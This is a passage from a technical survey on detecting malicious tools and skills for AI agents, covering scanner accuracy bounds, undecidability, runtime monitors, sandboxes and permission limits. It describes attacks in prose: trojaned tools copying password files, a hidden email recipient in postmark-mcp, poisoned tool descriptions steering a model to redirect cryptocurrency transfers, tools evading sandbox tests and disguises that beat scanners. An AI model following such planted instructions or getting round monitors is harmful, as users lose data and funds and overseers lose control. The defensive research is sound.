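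The same comparison would work in a sandbox if the agent sent a test email during the session. A rule that checks only for approved destinations, like SkillDetonate's, would allow the request if Postmark's service was on the list. On a live system, the email provider's logs may also show the extra recipient. Postmark advises anyone who used the package to check those logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

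## Are the limits of detection structural or a matter of implementation?

A detector can fail to detect a malicious tool for three reasons. The text, code, traffic or records it receives may lack the information that distinguishes the tool from a benign one. The question of whether the tool is malicious may be undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. Or the detector may have the information it needs and use it badly.

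A detection failure is structural if no detector with the same inputs could avoid it, as when information is missing, or if no detector at all could avoid it, as when the problem is undecidable. A failure is an implementation limit if the detector uses the available information poorly, which better rules, models, training or test conditions could fix. Anyone paying for a better detector needs to know which kind of limit they face, because a larger model can't use evidence that is missing from its input.

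### Two tools with the same view

The weather tool whose hidden code copies the password file has exactly the same description as the harmless version. A scanner that reads only descriptions receives the same input for both, so it cannot tell them apart.

Some detectors give varying answers to the same input, so the general proof uses probabilities. Let v be a view, and let f(v) be the probability that the detector flags a tool with that view. If a malicious tool and an honest one both have the view v, the detector flags each with probability f(v). Suppose every malicious tool in a test has an honest twin with the same view. Then recall and the false positive rate both equal some number r, and balanced accuracy is (r + 1 − r) / 2 = 0.5. The proof does not depend on how the detector works, so it applies equally to a list of text patterns and to the most capable language model.

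In most tests, the views of malicious and benign tools overlap only partly. Let P(v) be the share of malicious tools with the view v, and Q(v) the share of benign tools with it. The total variation distance, d, measures how much these two distributions differ. It is the sum of P(v) − Q(v) over every view that is more common among malicious tools. It is 0 if both groups have the same mix of views, and 1 if they have no views in common.

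Now let R be recall and F the false positive rate:

R − F = Σ P(v) f(v) − Σ Q(v) f(v) = Σ [P(v) − Q(v)] f(v) ≤ d

The inequality holds because f(v) is at most 1, and views that are more common among benign tools can only lower the sum. Balanced accuracy is (R + 1 − F) / 2, so it is at most (1 + d) / 2. A detector reaches this maximum if it flags exactly the views that are more common among malicious tools, but its designer would need to know P and Q to build it.

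For example, suppose 20% of malicious tools have poisoned descriptions unlike any benign tool's, and the other 80% have the same mix of descriptions as benign tools. Then d is 0.2, and no description scanner can score above 0.6. The best one would catch the 20% and raise no false alarms.

In MCPTrojanBench, the trojaned tools keep their original descriptions, so d is close to 0, though probably not exactly 0 because the test averages about 19 trojaned versions per tool and some tools may have more than others. The bound therefore predicts scores very close to 0.5, and Yuan and colleagues measured 0.485 for Snyk's scanner, 0.502 for Cisco's and 0.500 for Ramparts. Failed scans may also have shifted these scores slightly. Snyk's scanner returned no valid result in about 7% of cases, which the researchers counted as benign.

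The same argument explains why GPT-5.2 scored 0.501 when it judged the agent's record, since a trojaned tool returns the same outputs as the original. The argument would not fully apply to a record with precise timings, because hidden code takes time to run and could make two records differ even if every output were identical.

### Why a low score doesn't prove a structural limit

The bound also implies that if a detector achieves a balanced accuracy of b, then d for its view must be at least 2b − 1, apart from sampling error. One good detector therefore shows that the information needed for good detection was available to every other detector with the same view.

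ShieldNet's score of 0.987 on decrypted traffic means d was at least 0.974 in that test. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored below 0.8 on the same traffic, so nearly all their errors were due to implementation. Before its training, ShieldNet's small model did worse than guessing, and someone who had tested only that version might have concluded that network traffic can't reveal trojaned tools.

ShieldNet's drop to 0.551 without decryption is harder to interpret, because encrypted traffic contains more information than that score reflects. Yuan and colleagues also tested a version that received the raw encrypted packets instead of a list of events. Its balanced accuracy was 0.669, even though many recordings were too long for the model and had to be cut short. For raw encrypted packets, d was therefore at least 0.338, so 0.551 can't be the highest score possible without decryption. Decryption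 clearly helps, but nobody knows how well a detector designed for encrypted traffic could do.

Near-chance scores alone are therefore ambiguous. The case against description scanners rests mainly on the design of Yuan and colleagues' test, which gave malicious and benign tools identical descriptions.

### What a wider view changes

Giving a detector extra information can't reduce d, because the detector can ignore it. If the description scanner also receives the weather tool's source code, its input differs between the honest and trojaned versions, so the proof that it must treat them alike no longer applies.

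Cisco's MCP Scanner appears to show the effect. It scored near chance on descriptions in Yuan and colleagues' test, but when it read code in Hu and colleagues' test, it caught about 86% of the trojaned tools that sent their inputs to an outside address. However, these results come from different experiments:

- *Version.* Neither paper gives the scanner's version number. Yuan and colleagues say only that they used the latest one.
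- *Settings.* Yuan and colleagues gave the scanner metadata. Hu and colleagues describe it as analysing code with text patterns, a language model and Cisco's own detection engines.
- *Tools and attacks.* Hu and colleagues used only Python tools and added one short function to each. Yuan and colleagues used servers in several programming languages and 29 network attacks.
- *False alarms.* Hu and colleagues counted them per code repository, and Yuan and colleagues per tool.

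The difference between the two recall figures therefore does not measure how much code access helps. But something in the code must account for most of the 86%. Hu and colleagues chose at random which of their real tools to alter and which to leave benign, and the altered tools kept their interfaces, so descriptions alone could not have produced such high recall with false alarms on only 0.6% of benign repositories. A researcher could measure the effect by running one version of the scanner in both modes on the same tools.

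A scanner can have access to the code and still use it poorly. The same scanner caught none of the trojaned tools that added false database records or took over the graphics processor. Extra material can also make a detector worse, as happened when Truong-Le and colleagues gave their models static findings along with a skill's files. The models still had the files, so this was a failure of implementation.

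Some limits on what a detector can see are harder to remove. Scanners normally can't access the code on a remote server, and they can't check an instruction page that its author hasn't written yet.

### Cohen's proof that perfect detection is impossible

A scanner can't always correctly predict what a program will do, even if it has all of the program's code. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proved this for viruses, defined as programs that infect other programs. The proof also applies to trojaned tools.

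Suppose someone has a perfect detector, D, which always finishes and always gives the right answer. An attacker writes a weather tool, T, that contains a copy of D and starts by running D on T's own code. If D's verdict is "malicious", T only returns the forecast, so D has flagged a harmless tool. If the verdict is "benign", T also sends the user's passwords to the attacker, so D has passed a harmful one. Either way D is wrong, so a perfect detector can't exist.

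The attacker doesn't need to have D, because the proof requires only that a program like T could exist. Adding T to a list of known malware just creates a new detector, and the same construction gives a new tool on which that detector fails.

Cohen used a similar argument to show that no program can always determine whether two programs are equivalent. A scanner can therefore list the lines that changed in an update, but no general method can tell in every case whether the changes affect what the tool does. Content hashes avoid the problem by requiring identical files, but this also rejects harmless changes.

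### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that every detector is wrong about at least one possible program, but it doesn't limit how accurate a detector can be on the tools people publish. None of the measured failures in earlier sections involved a tool like T, so undecidability doesn't explain why one scanner has 36% recall and another 98%.

A detector can also avoid one kind of error entirely by accepting more of the other. Flagging every tool would catch all the malicious ones, but it would be useless. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify is a more practical example. It would refuse T unless T's author had declared access to the password file, and the refusal would be a false alarm if T never stole anything. Cohen suggested accepting both false alarms and misses in return for catching many viruses.

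The proof only works if the language is general enough for a tool to run a detector on itself, so another way around it is to restrict the language in which developers write tools. Many weather tools, for example, could be little more than a form with a web address, a field for the city and a template for the answer. A checker could read every possible destination from such a form, but developers could not write more complicated tools this way. Evans (2017) argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and points out that the theoretical results concern general-purpose computers.

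A marketplace could also ask authors to prove that their tools obey a particular rule. In proof-carrying code, the author supplies a formal proof with the program, and the user's machine checks the proof before running the program. Computers can check a proof easily, even when finding one is hard. The guarantee covers only the stated rule, and the marketplace would have to turn away honest authors who couldn't produce a proof.

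### What a monitor can enforce

A behavioural monitor has an easier task than Cohen's detector in one respect, because it doesn't have to predict anything. If T reads the password file and sends it away, the monitor can record both actions as they happen.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. He considered monitors that follow the steps of a single run and stop the program just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which state that some specified bad thing never happens. The rule must meet three conditions:

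1. It judges each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make the run acceptable.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

In Schneider's simplest example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, in which the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, in which sending is forbidden. This rule would stop the trojaned weather tool, but also a legitimate one that reads the user's preferred temperature unit from a file before it contacts the weather service. A monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than its designer wants, but this causes false alarms.

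Schneider also showed that no such monitor can exactly enforce a ban on information flow, the rule that secrets must not influence what leaves the machine. For example, two versions of a tool might both open the password file and then send the number 8 to a server. One always sends 8, while the other sends the length of the user's password, which happens to be eight characters. The record of actions is the same for both. To tell them apart, a tester would need a second run with a password of a different length.

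This gives a sandbox an advantage over a live monitor, because a tester can repeat a task with different planted secrets and compare the results. Taint tracking needs only one run, but it may miss a secret that affects the output without being copied into it.

It is also difficult for a monitor to prevent harm that consists of lost time. Hu and colleagues' delaying tools wait at least 60 seconds before responding. A monitor can stop such a tool after a minute, but the user has already lost that minute. Schneider concludes that a monitor can enforce a limit measured in a program's steps but not one measured in seconds, because it can't stop time from passing. Basin (2012) refines Schneider's account by separating actions that a monitor can stop from actions it can only observe.

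Even a suitable rule works only if the monitor observes every relevant action, can stop the program, and is safe from tampering by it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule has to cover them all. ShieldNet only raises alerts, so it enforces nothing. No monitor on the user's machine can stop code on a remote MCP server. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) later found that Schneider's class includes some policies that no monitor can enforce.

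Cohen argued that perfect detection by behaviour is undecidable too, but he was asking whether a program's use of the system is legitimate. Schneider's monitors check only whether the program has broken a fixed rule, so the two results are compatible. The hard part is writing a rule that forbids harmful uses and allows legitimate ones.

### Rare triggers

A tool may do harm in only a small fraction of its runs. If each run independently reveals the harm with probability p, then the probability that n runs all reveal nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that at least one reveals the harm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

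If p is 1%, then 100 runs reveal the harm with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance of revealing harm per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. A tool that does harm in 3% of its runs would still pass 100 runs about 5% of the time. If the rate were 1%, testers would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. Those runs would take nearly 13 hours at SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per skill. An attacker could still cause about 100 harmful runs a day at the same 1% rate if 10,000 people each used the tool once daily.

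As long as p is above zero, this is an implementation limit, and more runs will eventually overcome it. Raising p, for example by using a more obedient test agent, is usually more efficient than adding runs.

More runs don't help if the condition can't occur in the test. If a tool attacks only on a particular company's network, p is 0 in an ordinary sandbox, so the chance of seeing the attack, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, is 0 for any number of runs. Repeating the same request also helps little, because the runs are not independent. A tester gains more by varying the date, the task, the files and the accounts.

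A content scanner may detect such tools more easily, because the code for a rare attack is always in the file. The condition itself can also be a clue, since a legitimate weather tool has little need to check which company it is running in. This doesn't help if the harmful code arrives from elsewhere only when the condition is met.

### Tools that behave differently under test

Some malicious programs check whether they are running in a sandbox and behave harmlessly if they are. The sandbox recording then matches that of a harmless tool, so by the same-view argument, no detector can find the attack from that recording alone.

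But the tool also has to distinguish the sandbox from real users' machines, and the same bound limits how well it can do so. Let e be the total variation distance between what the tool can observe in the two environments. Its balanced accuracy is at most (1 + e) / 2. If e were 0, the tool would have to attack in the sandbox just as often as in real use.

Testers can reduce e by making the sandbox more realistic, with plausible files, a history of earlier work and outside services that respond. They probably can't reduce it to 0, because a convincing copy of someone's work environment is expensive to build and maintain. A live monitor avoids most of this problem because the tool is already running on a real machine, though the monitor can leave traces of its own.

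MalTool and MCPTrojanBench can't show how common or successful tools designed to avoid testing are, because the hidden code in both runs on every call. Sandbox results are therefore likely to be better on tools that always attack than on tools that evade testing.

### Harm that depends on what the user wanted

The same action can harm one user and help another. Suppose two companies install identical email tools that copy every message to a fixed address. One company wanted the copies as an archive, and the other doesn't know about them. The code, system calls and network traffic are the same in both cases, so no detector that receives only these can classify both correctly.

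Cohen noticed early on that a virus requests the same services from a computer as legitimate programs do, so detecting it by its behaviour requires a definition of legitimate use. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition, even though this is what its user wants.

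Whether an action looks malicious also depends on the tool's purpose. Adding a database record, one of the attacks in MalTool, would be normal for a contact manager but suspicious for a weather tool. Hu and colleagues recommend that future detectors analyse code and descriptions together.

Information about the user's intent can help a monitor detect more. The monitor might, for example, check the company's settings for an archive address. If nobody has written down what the user wants, the monitor can only ask, and sometimes the user doesn't know either. A person who asks an agent to recommend a credit card may have no opinion on whether commissions should influence the answer until someone explains that they do.

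### Classifying the main failures

The table gives the likely cause of each failure and a test that could confirm it. "Missing information" means the limit is structural for the view in question, though a wider view might remove it.

| Failure | Kind of limit | Test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A description scanner misses a trojaned tool | Missing information | Compare the descriptions of the original and trojaned versions. If they match, scan the code instead. |
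| A large model wrongly flags routine network traffic | Implementation | Train another model on similar traffic and test both on the same recordings. ShieldNet has already passed this test. |
| A network monitor misses files deleted on the user's machine | Missing information | Record system calls during the same runs and check whether they reveal the deletion. |
| Fixed rules miss an attack that is present in the files | Implementation | Give the same files to an LLM judge or to a scanner with better rules. |
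| A scanner passes a tool that later fetches harmful content | Missing information at the time of the check | Compare the installed files and the fetched content before and after the change. |
| A sandbox agent ignores a malicious instruction | Implementation | Repeat the run with an agent that follows every instruction. |
| A rare trigger doesn't fire in a sandbox | Implementation if it could fire there; missing information if it could not | Increase the number of runs, then create the suspected condition deliberately. |
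| A tool behaves well only under test | Missing information | Run it in a more realistic environment with planted secrets and compare the recordings. |
| A remote server's operator secretly keeps users' documents | Missing information for anyone outside the server | Have an auditor inspect the server's code and logs. |
| A detector can't tell a wanted email copy from an unwanted one | Missing information | Ask the users, then test whether their answers or settings separate the cases. |
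| Every detector is wrong about some possible program | Undecidability | No experiment is needed, because Cohen's proof settles it. |

A few failures have more than one possible cause. Cisco's scanner may have missed the false database records because it didn't use the code well, didn't compare the code with the tool's purpose, or because the added record was not clearly harmful. Testing the same tools with and without their descriptions would help separate these explanations.

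### Is content scanning fundamentally limited?

Several researchers say the limits are structural, but they mean different things by it. Yuan and colleagues call defences that inspect metadata, prompts or transcripts "structurally blind" to trojaned tools. The same-view argument proves them right about descriptions. Their paper also applies this criticism to MCP scanners in general, including some that can read code. That goes further than the evidence, because the paper tested scanners only on metadata, and a trojaned tool's code differs from the original.

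Hu and colleagues say current program analysis has "fundamental limitations", citing attacks that remained hard to detect even when they combined six scanners. But the combined scanner caught nearly all of the trojaned tools that added database records, and its larger weakness was false alarms. These results are good evidence against the scanners they tested, but they don't show that a better one is impossible.

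Bhardwaj correctly objects that existing scanners can't prove a tool is safe because they rely on heuristics. That matters to anyone who needs a guarantee. But a scanner can catch most attacks without such a proof, and SkillFortify, which does offer one, had only 56.6% recall on Malicious SkillBench.

Ji and colleagues describe static matching as "incomplete by construction", because a finite set of rules can't cover every way to write an attack. Every scanner they surveyed either skipped some files or folders or considered only part of the text. In their tests, one kind of disguise got malicious skills past all eight scanners more than 90% of the time. These failures are serious, but most don't look structural for a scanner that reads the whole skill. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, a malicious skill's behaviour comes entirely from the contents of its folder, so the evidence is there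 even if it is hard to interpret.

Results from LLM judges also suggest that many misses come from implementation. In Guo and colleagues' test, turning on the judge greatly raised the recall of both Cisco's and Sentry's scanners. With the judge on, Sentry's scanner had 98.4% recall and a 23.4% false positive rate, so R − F was 0.75 and d for the skills' files must have been at least 0.75. Fixed rules had left most of the information in those files unused. The remaining false alarms could be due to the judge or to a real overlap between benign and malicious skills, and the test can't show which.

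These values of d apply to a fixed collection of attacks, but attackers can change their methods. Cohen observed that for any particular detector, someone can write a virus that gets past it, even though each virus can be caught by some detector. An attacker who studies a scanner will choose attacks that look more like honest tools, which lowers d for the scanner's view.

How far an attacker can lower d depends on what the view contains. Making a trojaned tool's description identical to the original takes no effort. Disguising its code takes more work, and the code still has to do the harm. If a monitor records the harmful action itself, such as a password file leaving the machine, the attacker can't remove the difference without giving up the attack. The difference can still be very small. In postmark-mcp, it was one extra recipient in a request the tool had to send anyway.

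## How should scanning and monitoring be combined?

Malicious tools are rare in most marketplaces, so even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. In a marketplace of 100,000 skills, 160 would be malicious at the 0.16% share that Liu and colleagues confirmed in two registries. The table applies the published rates for two content scanners and one sandbox to that example.

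| Detector | Malicious skills caught (of 160) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode with LLM judge | 157 | 23,388 | 0.7% |
| VirusTotal | 35 | 100 | 26% |
| SkillDetonate | 140 | 1,997 | 6.5% |

At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing the alarms from Sentry's scanner would take a person about 3,900 hours. Reviewing VirusTotal's would take less than three working days, but 125 malicious skills would stay on the marketplace. Liu and colleagues found the same problem with false alarms in real skills, where no static-only method they compared had a precision above 1.1%.

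The 0.16% figure includes only confirmed cases. The true share could be as high as 4% if most of the unconfirmed candidates were malicious, and the precision of Sentry's scanner would then rise to about 15%. The rates also come from different test sets. Guo and colleagues tested Sentry's scanner and VirusTotal on mostly generated malicious skills and popular benign ones, while Ji and colleagues measured SkillDetonate's recall on real attacks and its false positive rate on synthetic benign skills. The table is therefore more useful for judging the scale of the problem than for ranking the three detectors.

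### Any detector or all of them

A marketplace with several detectors can flag a skill if any of them flags it, or only if all of them do. If the detectors' errors are independent and their recalls are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the "any" rule has a recall of 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃), and the "all" rule has a recall of r₁r₂r₃. The same formulas work for false positive rates. For the three detectors above, they give:

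| Rule | Malicious skills caught (of 160) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | almost all | about 25,000 |
| At least two | 142 | 492 |
| All three | 30 | fewer than 1 |

Flagging a skill when any of the three detectors flags it produces more false alarms than the noisiest detector alone, and requiring all three to agree catches fewer attacks than the weakest detector alone. Requiring two of the three looks much better, but VirusTotal flags so few skills that this mostly means requiring Sentry's scanner and SkillDetonate to agree.

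Scanners also disagree about skills in real marketplaces. Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them (39%), and all three flagged 446 (0.7%). *Context Matters* (2026) found that five scanners agreed on only 33 of 27,111 skills on another marketplace. Neither comparison shows which alarms were correct, and Xiong and Zhang warn that a majority vote can't replace human judgement.

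Scanners may also flag the same skill for different reasons. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) measured how far pairs of scanners agreed on the types of risk in a skill by dividing the number of risks that both reported by the number that at least one reported. The average was 0.169 for Snyk's scanner and one called Agent Trust Hub, and 0.052 for NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Agent Trust Hub. Two alarms are therefore weaker confirmation than they seem unless they point to the same behaviour. Adding a scanner can also bring nothing new. In the same study, Socket reported no risks beyond those found by the other three marketplace scanners.

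Guo and colleagues tried using older security tools to confirm the alarms of a stronger scanner, AI-Infra-Guard. They kept an alarm only if at least one of two other tools also flagged the skill. Even with the best pair, F1 rose only from 0.856 to 0.859. They argue that voting can't help much when all the tools miss the same evidence, in this case whether a skill's code and instructions fit its advertised task.

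### Sending only the scanner's alarms to a sandbox

A marketplace could run Sentry's scanner first, send only the skills it flags to SkillDetonate, and reject a skill only if both detectors flag it. If the detectors' errors were independent, this would reject about 137 malicious skills and 468 benign ones, for a precision of about 23%.

At 153 seconds per skill, the sandbox would need about 1,000 machine-hours for the 23,545 flagged skills, compared with 4,250 for all 100,000. Scanning all 100,000 first would add about 580 hours, at the 21 seconds per skill that Ji and colleagues measured for Cisco's scanner. The order of the two detectors affects the total machine time but not which skills are rejected.

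The estimate of 137 barely depends on the assumption that the two detectors make errors independently. SkillDetonate would miss about 20 of the 160 malicious skills and Sentry's scanner about 3, so both would flag between 137 and 140, depending on how much their misses overlap. The number of false alarms is much less certain. It could be anywhere from 0, if the detectors never wrongly flagged the same skill, to 1,997, if Sentry's scanner also flagged every benign skill that SkillDetonate did.

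LLM judges and sandboxes probably share some false alarms, because the features of popular skills that mislead the judges can also break a sandbox's rules. In Liu and colleagues' study, 605 (15%) of the 4,130 candidates that static checks flagged but reviewers didn't confirm also behaved suspiciously in the sandbox. That sandbox had looser rules than SkillDetonate, so the 15% doesn't carry over directly, but it is far above the 2% in the calculation.

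A marketplace that runs only flagged skills in the sandbox can't catch attacks that the scanner passed, and it learns little about what the scanner misses. Pandey and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing which skills to run without using any earlier scan. A small random check of the passed skills wouldn't be enough, though. In this example, Sentry's scanner would pass about 76,000 skills, only about 3 of them malicious, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

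### Detectors that work in stages

Several scanners already use a cheap check to decide which skills need an expensive one. Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, describe a scanner with three layers:

1. Fixed rules examine the text, code structure and metadata, and give the skill a risk score. Skills that score below 0.3 pass.
2. A language model answers four separate questions about each remaining skill. It checks whether the instructions match the stated purpose, whether the permissions are necessary, whether anything is concealed, and whether the scripts match the documentation.
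3. Three models from different companies vote on the skills that still look risky. If they disagree, they read one another's evidence and vote again. If two then vote "safe" and one "malicious", SkillSieve holds the skill for a person to review.

Hou and Yang tested it on 55 malicious and 335 benign skills.

| Layers used | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55 | 106 |
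| Rules and four questions | 55 | 28 |
| All three | 52 | 5 |

The last layer removed 23 false alarms but also dismissed three real attacks. Holding split votes for review kept a fourth from being dismissed, a skill called grok-scraper that two of the three models classified as safe.

At these rates, SkillSieve would catch 151 of the 160 malicious skills in the example and raise about 1,490 false alarms. The false-alarm estimate is based on only five errors, so the true number could be anywhere from about 500 to 3,400. The first layer had perfect recall, but Hou and Yang chose its threshold so that no malicious skill in this test would score below it, and recall could be lower on other skills. The first layer sent only 14% of 49,592 real ClawHub skills to the next layer, compared with 32% of the benign skills in the test, so false alarms may be less common on the marketplace.

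The estimated cost is $0.006 per skill, or about $600 for 100,000. SkillGate, which uses text patterns to select extracts for its judge, has a similar balance of errors. Yang and colleagues measured a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 1.13%. At those rates, it would catch 123 malicious skills here and raise about 1,130 false alarms. A competing scanner that sent every file to the same model had an F1 of 0.287, compared with 0.817 for SkillGate. A good first stage may therefore make a judge more accurate as well as cheaper, although the two scanners also differ in other ways.

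AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's scanner, instead uses its first stage only to guide an LLM judge. Static rules search a skill for signs of danger, such as a hidden instruction or a script that reads login keys, but a match can't decide the verdict. The judge then opens files, decodes disguised text, and checks web addresses and file hashes against Tencent's records of known threats, but never runs the skill. It can label a skill "suspicious" when the evidence of intent is unclear, and a marketplace could send the skills with that label to a sandbox.

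For MCP servers, AI-Infra-Guard can either read the source code or call a live server's tools with test inputs and examine the replies. The second method doesn't need the code, but it would miss a trojaned tool that returns normal replies. For each kind of risk, Yang and colleagues at Tencent recommend the method that uses the fewest resources while still producing sufficient evidence. By that standard, a hash check is enough for a known malicious file, but neither of AI-Infra-Guard's two methods supplies the evidence needed to detect a trojaned tool on a remote server.

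The choice of model can matter as much as the arrangement of stages. On Tencent's own benchmark, AI-Infra-Guard's false positive rate was 1.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18.7% with GPT-5.5, while recall was above 96% with both. The lower rate is uncertain because the published rates are consistent with a set of only 166 benign skills, in which 1.2% would be two false positives.

*SkillsMetric* (2026) proposes a longer sequence. Static rules check more than 100 skills a second, a language model reviews the roughly 2% that the rules can't classify confidently, and a sandbox limits the damage from anything they miss. By the paper's estimate, this would cost about one fiftieth as much as reviewing every skill with a model. The detection rate of the whole sequence has not been measured.

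A marketplace can also combine evidence before reaching a verdict, as Truong-Le and colleagues did by giving their models static findings and sandbox evidence together. This takes more computation than filtering first because every skill has to run, but a weak first stage can't discard an attack before it is run.

### Limiting what a tool can reach

Permission limits reduce the harm a malicious tool can do, even if nobody has detected it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies such limits to MCP servers. The server's developer supplies a manifest listing the general abilities the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. Before the server starts, the user approves specific folders, web addresses and environment variables. AgentBound then runs the server in an isolated container that blocks access to everything else.

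With these limits, the trojaned weather tool could contact its forecast service but could not open the password file or reach the attacker's address. AgentBound blocked a similar attack in a test where a maps server tried to replace its usual address with another. In all, it prevented nine attacks in tests on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections.

AgentBound couldn't prevent attacks that stayed within the approved permissions. In one attack, a server's poisoned description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another tool. That tool was allowed to make transfers, so AgentBound didn't block them. It would also fail against postmark-mcp, because the hidden copy of each email went through the service that the tool needed.

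*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) identifies the same gap in systems that check permission for each call. These systems can confirm that a tool may contact an address, but they don't inspect sensitive content sent there as an ordinary input. Stricter permissions can also block legitimate requests that differ slightly from the expected ones.

Someone has to write the permission lists, or manifests. Bühler and colleagues used language models to generate manifests for 296 popular servers and asked the developers of 96 to check them. Most developers didn't answer, but about 81% of those who gave a clear verdict accepted the manifest as correct. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of those 96 servers, and the automatic versions matched 96.5% of individual entries. The errors were mostly missing permissions, which would stop a tool from working properly rather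 than expose the user.

Running a server in the container added a few tenths of a second at startup and an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac. Approval requests are a larger burden than this delay, because the user must approve a tool again each time it works in a different folder.

A company may also want to forbid actions that aren't malicious. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, found 705 skills that had passed all of ClawHub's checks but told the agent to download a script and immediately run it. Honest software companies distribute installers this way, yet common security standards prohibit running unapproved scripts. One publisher accounted for 506 of the 705 skills. A manual check of 100 confirmed that 92 gave this instruction, and none of those 92 showed any sign of malicious intent.

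Taneja and Weber's company makes a gate that checks each command just before the agent runs it. A fixed program assigns the command to one of 33 classes and applies the company's policy for that class, without using a language model. In a test with 53 approved skills, the agent attempted a restricted action with 23 of them, and the gate stopped all 23. But when commands were deliberately disguised, using eight kinds of rewriting, the gate recognised an average of only 52%. The gate also runs on the same machine as the agent, so the agent could disable it.

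Their study also gives a reason to be careful about relaxing permissions after a good record. A tool that has completed ten actions without a problem could still have a failure rate as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.259)¹⁰ is about 0.05. Dropping the approval requirement after ten clean actions is therefore too lenient for anything that could expose passwords or delete files.

### A sequence from publication to use

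The table lists six stages in the order a tool would go through them. Version checks come first because a verdict is useful only if it applies to the files the agent will run.

| Stage | What it adds | Who can run it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version check | Confirms that the files match the approved ones | The marketplace records the hash; the agent program checks it | A tool that was malicious when approved |
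| Content scan | Finds harmful text and code before installation | Marketplace, company or user | Disguised attacks and content fetched later |
| Sandbox execution | Shows the tool's effects on planted secrets | Marketplace or company | Attacks that don't start during the test |
| Limited permissions | Blocks access the task doesn't need | Company or user | Misuse of permitted access |
| Live monitoring | Detects attacks that start only in real use | Company, or a user with suitable software | Harm that happens before the alert |
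| Response | Removes the tool and replaces stolen keys | Marketplace for listings; company or user for installed copies | Data the attacker already has |

The stages work better if each one uses the results of earlier stages. A scanner can flag which script the sandbox should trigger. The sandbox can record the addresses that the tool contacts in normal use, and a person can turn the legitimate ones into a permission list. A live monitor can use the same list to identify expected traffic, as Yuan and colleagues suggested for ShieldNet. AgentBound's manifests could supply much of the list.

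This sequence doesn't work for a remote MCP server, because users can't check its files or run their own copy. They can still limit what the agent sends to the server and monitor what the agent does with the server's replies.

Most developers won't set up six separate controls, so Gore built SHarD, a coding agent that installs with one command and already includes skill scanning, limits on file and network access, and restrictions on which tools the agent can call (*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, 2026). A company's security team could distribute it to developers with no security training. SHarD passed the applicable checks in a set of 23, as did the best-configured commercial agent. The checks tested only whether each control worked at a basic level, so they don't give a detection rate. Gore left out filters for malicious text in web pages and files because they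 slowed or disrupted the agents too much.

### Where to put the most effort

The main arguments for relying on scanning first are that it is fast and inexpensive, and that it can reject a tool before anyone installs it. SkillSieve's first layer checked all 49,592 ClawHub skills in 31 minutes on a $440 computer. A scanner can also point to the line that caused the alarm, so a reviewer can check the finding and an honest author can fix the problem. These advantages justify scanning every tool, but they are weaker reasons to let a scanner decide which tools need no further checks.

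The strongest argument for putting behaviour first is that attackers can disguise text and code more easily than harmful behaviour. Cisco's scanner had about 10% recall on Ji and colleagues' disguised skills. If a marketplace's filter did as badly and only flagged skills went to the sandbox, about 16 of the 160 malicious skills would reach the sandbox, which would catch about 14. Sending every skill to the sandbox would catch about 134, based on SkillDetonate's 84% recall on the same disguised skills. Ji and colleagues recommend using scanners as a lightweight first filter, but their results show that this is risky if the filter can pass a skill without a sandbox test. Sentry's scanner might do better, but nobody has tested it against the same disguises.

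Testing everything is also more practical than the 4,250-hour figure suggests. ClawHub grew by about 350 skills a day between March and June 2026, according to Xiong and Zhang's counts. One sandbox could test that many in about 15 hours, and at a 2% false positive rate, reviewers would have about seven false alarms a day. Updates would add to the load, but a large marketplace could run several sandboxes. It could then use the scan-first approach only for the backlog of older skills, though it would still need a scanner for attacks that a sandbox may not reveal, such as biased advice.

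Running the tool also shows actions that its documentation doesn't predict. Taneja and Weber recorded 144 commands that an agent ran while following 39 skills. Only 2 appeared word for word in the skills' documentation, and 50 were types of action that none of the documentation's code examples contained. This was a small test with one agent, but it supports checking actions as well as files.

Restricting permissions works regardless of how rare attacks are. A weather tool that can't open the password file can't steal it, whether 1 tool in 10 is malicious or 1 in 10,000. Instead of raising false alarms, restrictions sometimes block legitimate actions, but these mistakes are easier to resolve because the user can see exactly what the tool is requesting. For a tool with a narrow purpose, this is probably the best protection an individual can use, since it needs no malware expertise and works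 against attacks that nobody has seen before.

Narrowing permissions helps much less with tools that need broad access. A coding tool that can run any command and contact any website has few limits to break, and an email tool must be able to send private messages. Companies and marketplaces should therefore use most of their sandbox time, monitoring and human review on tools whose permissions they can't narrow.
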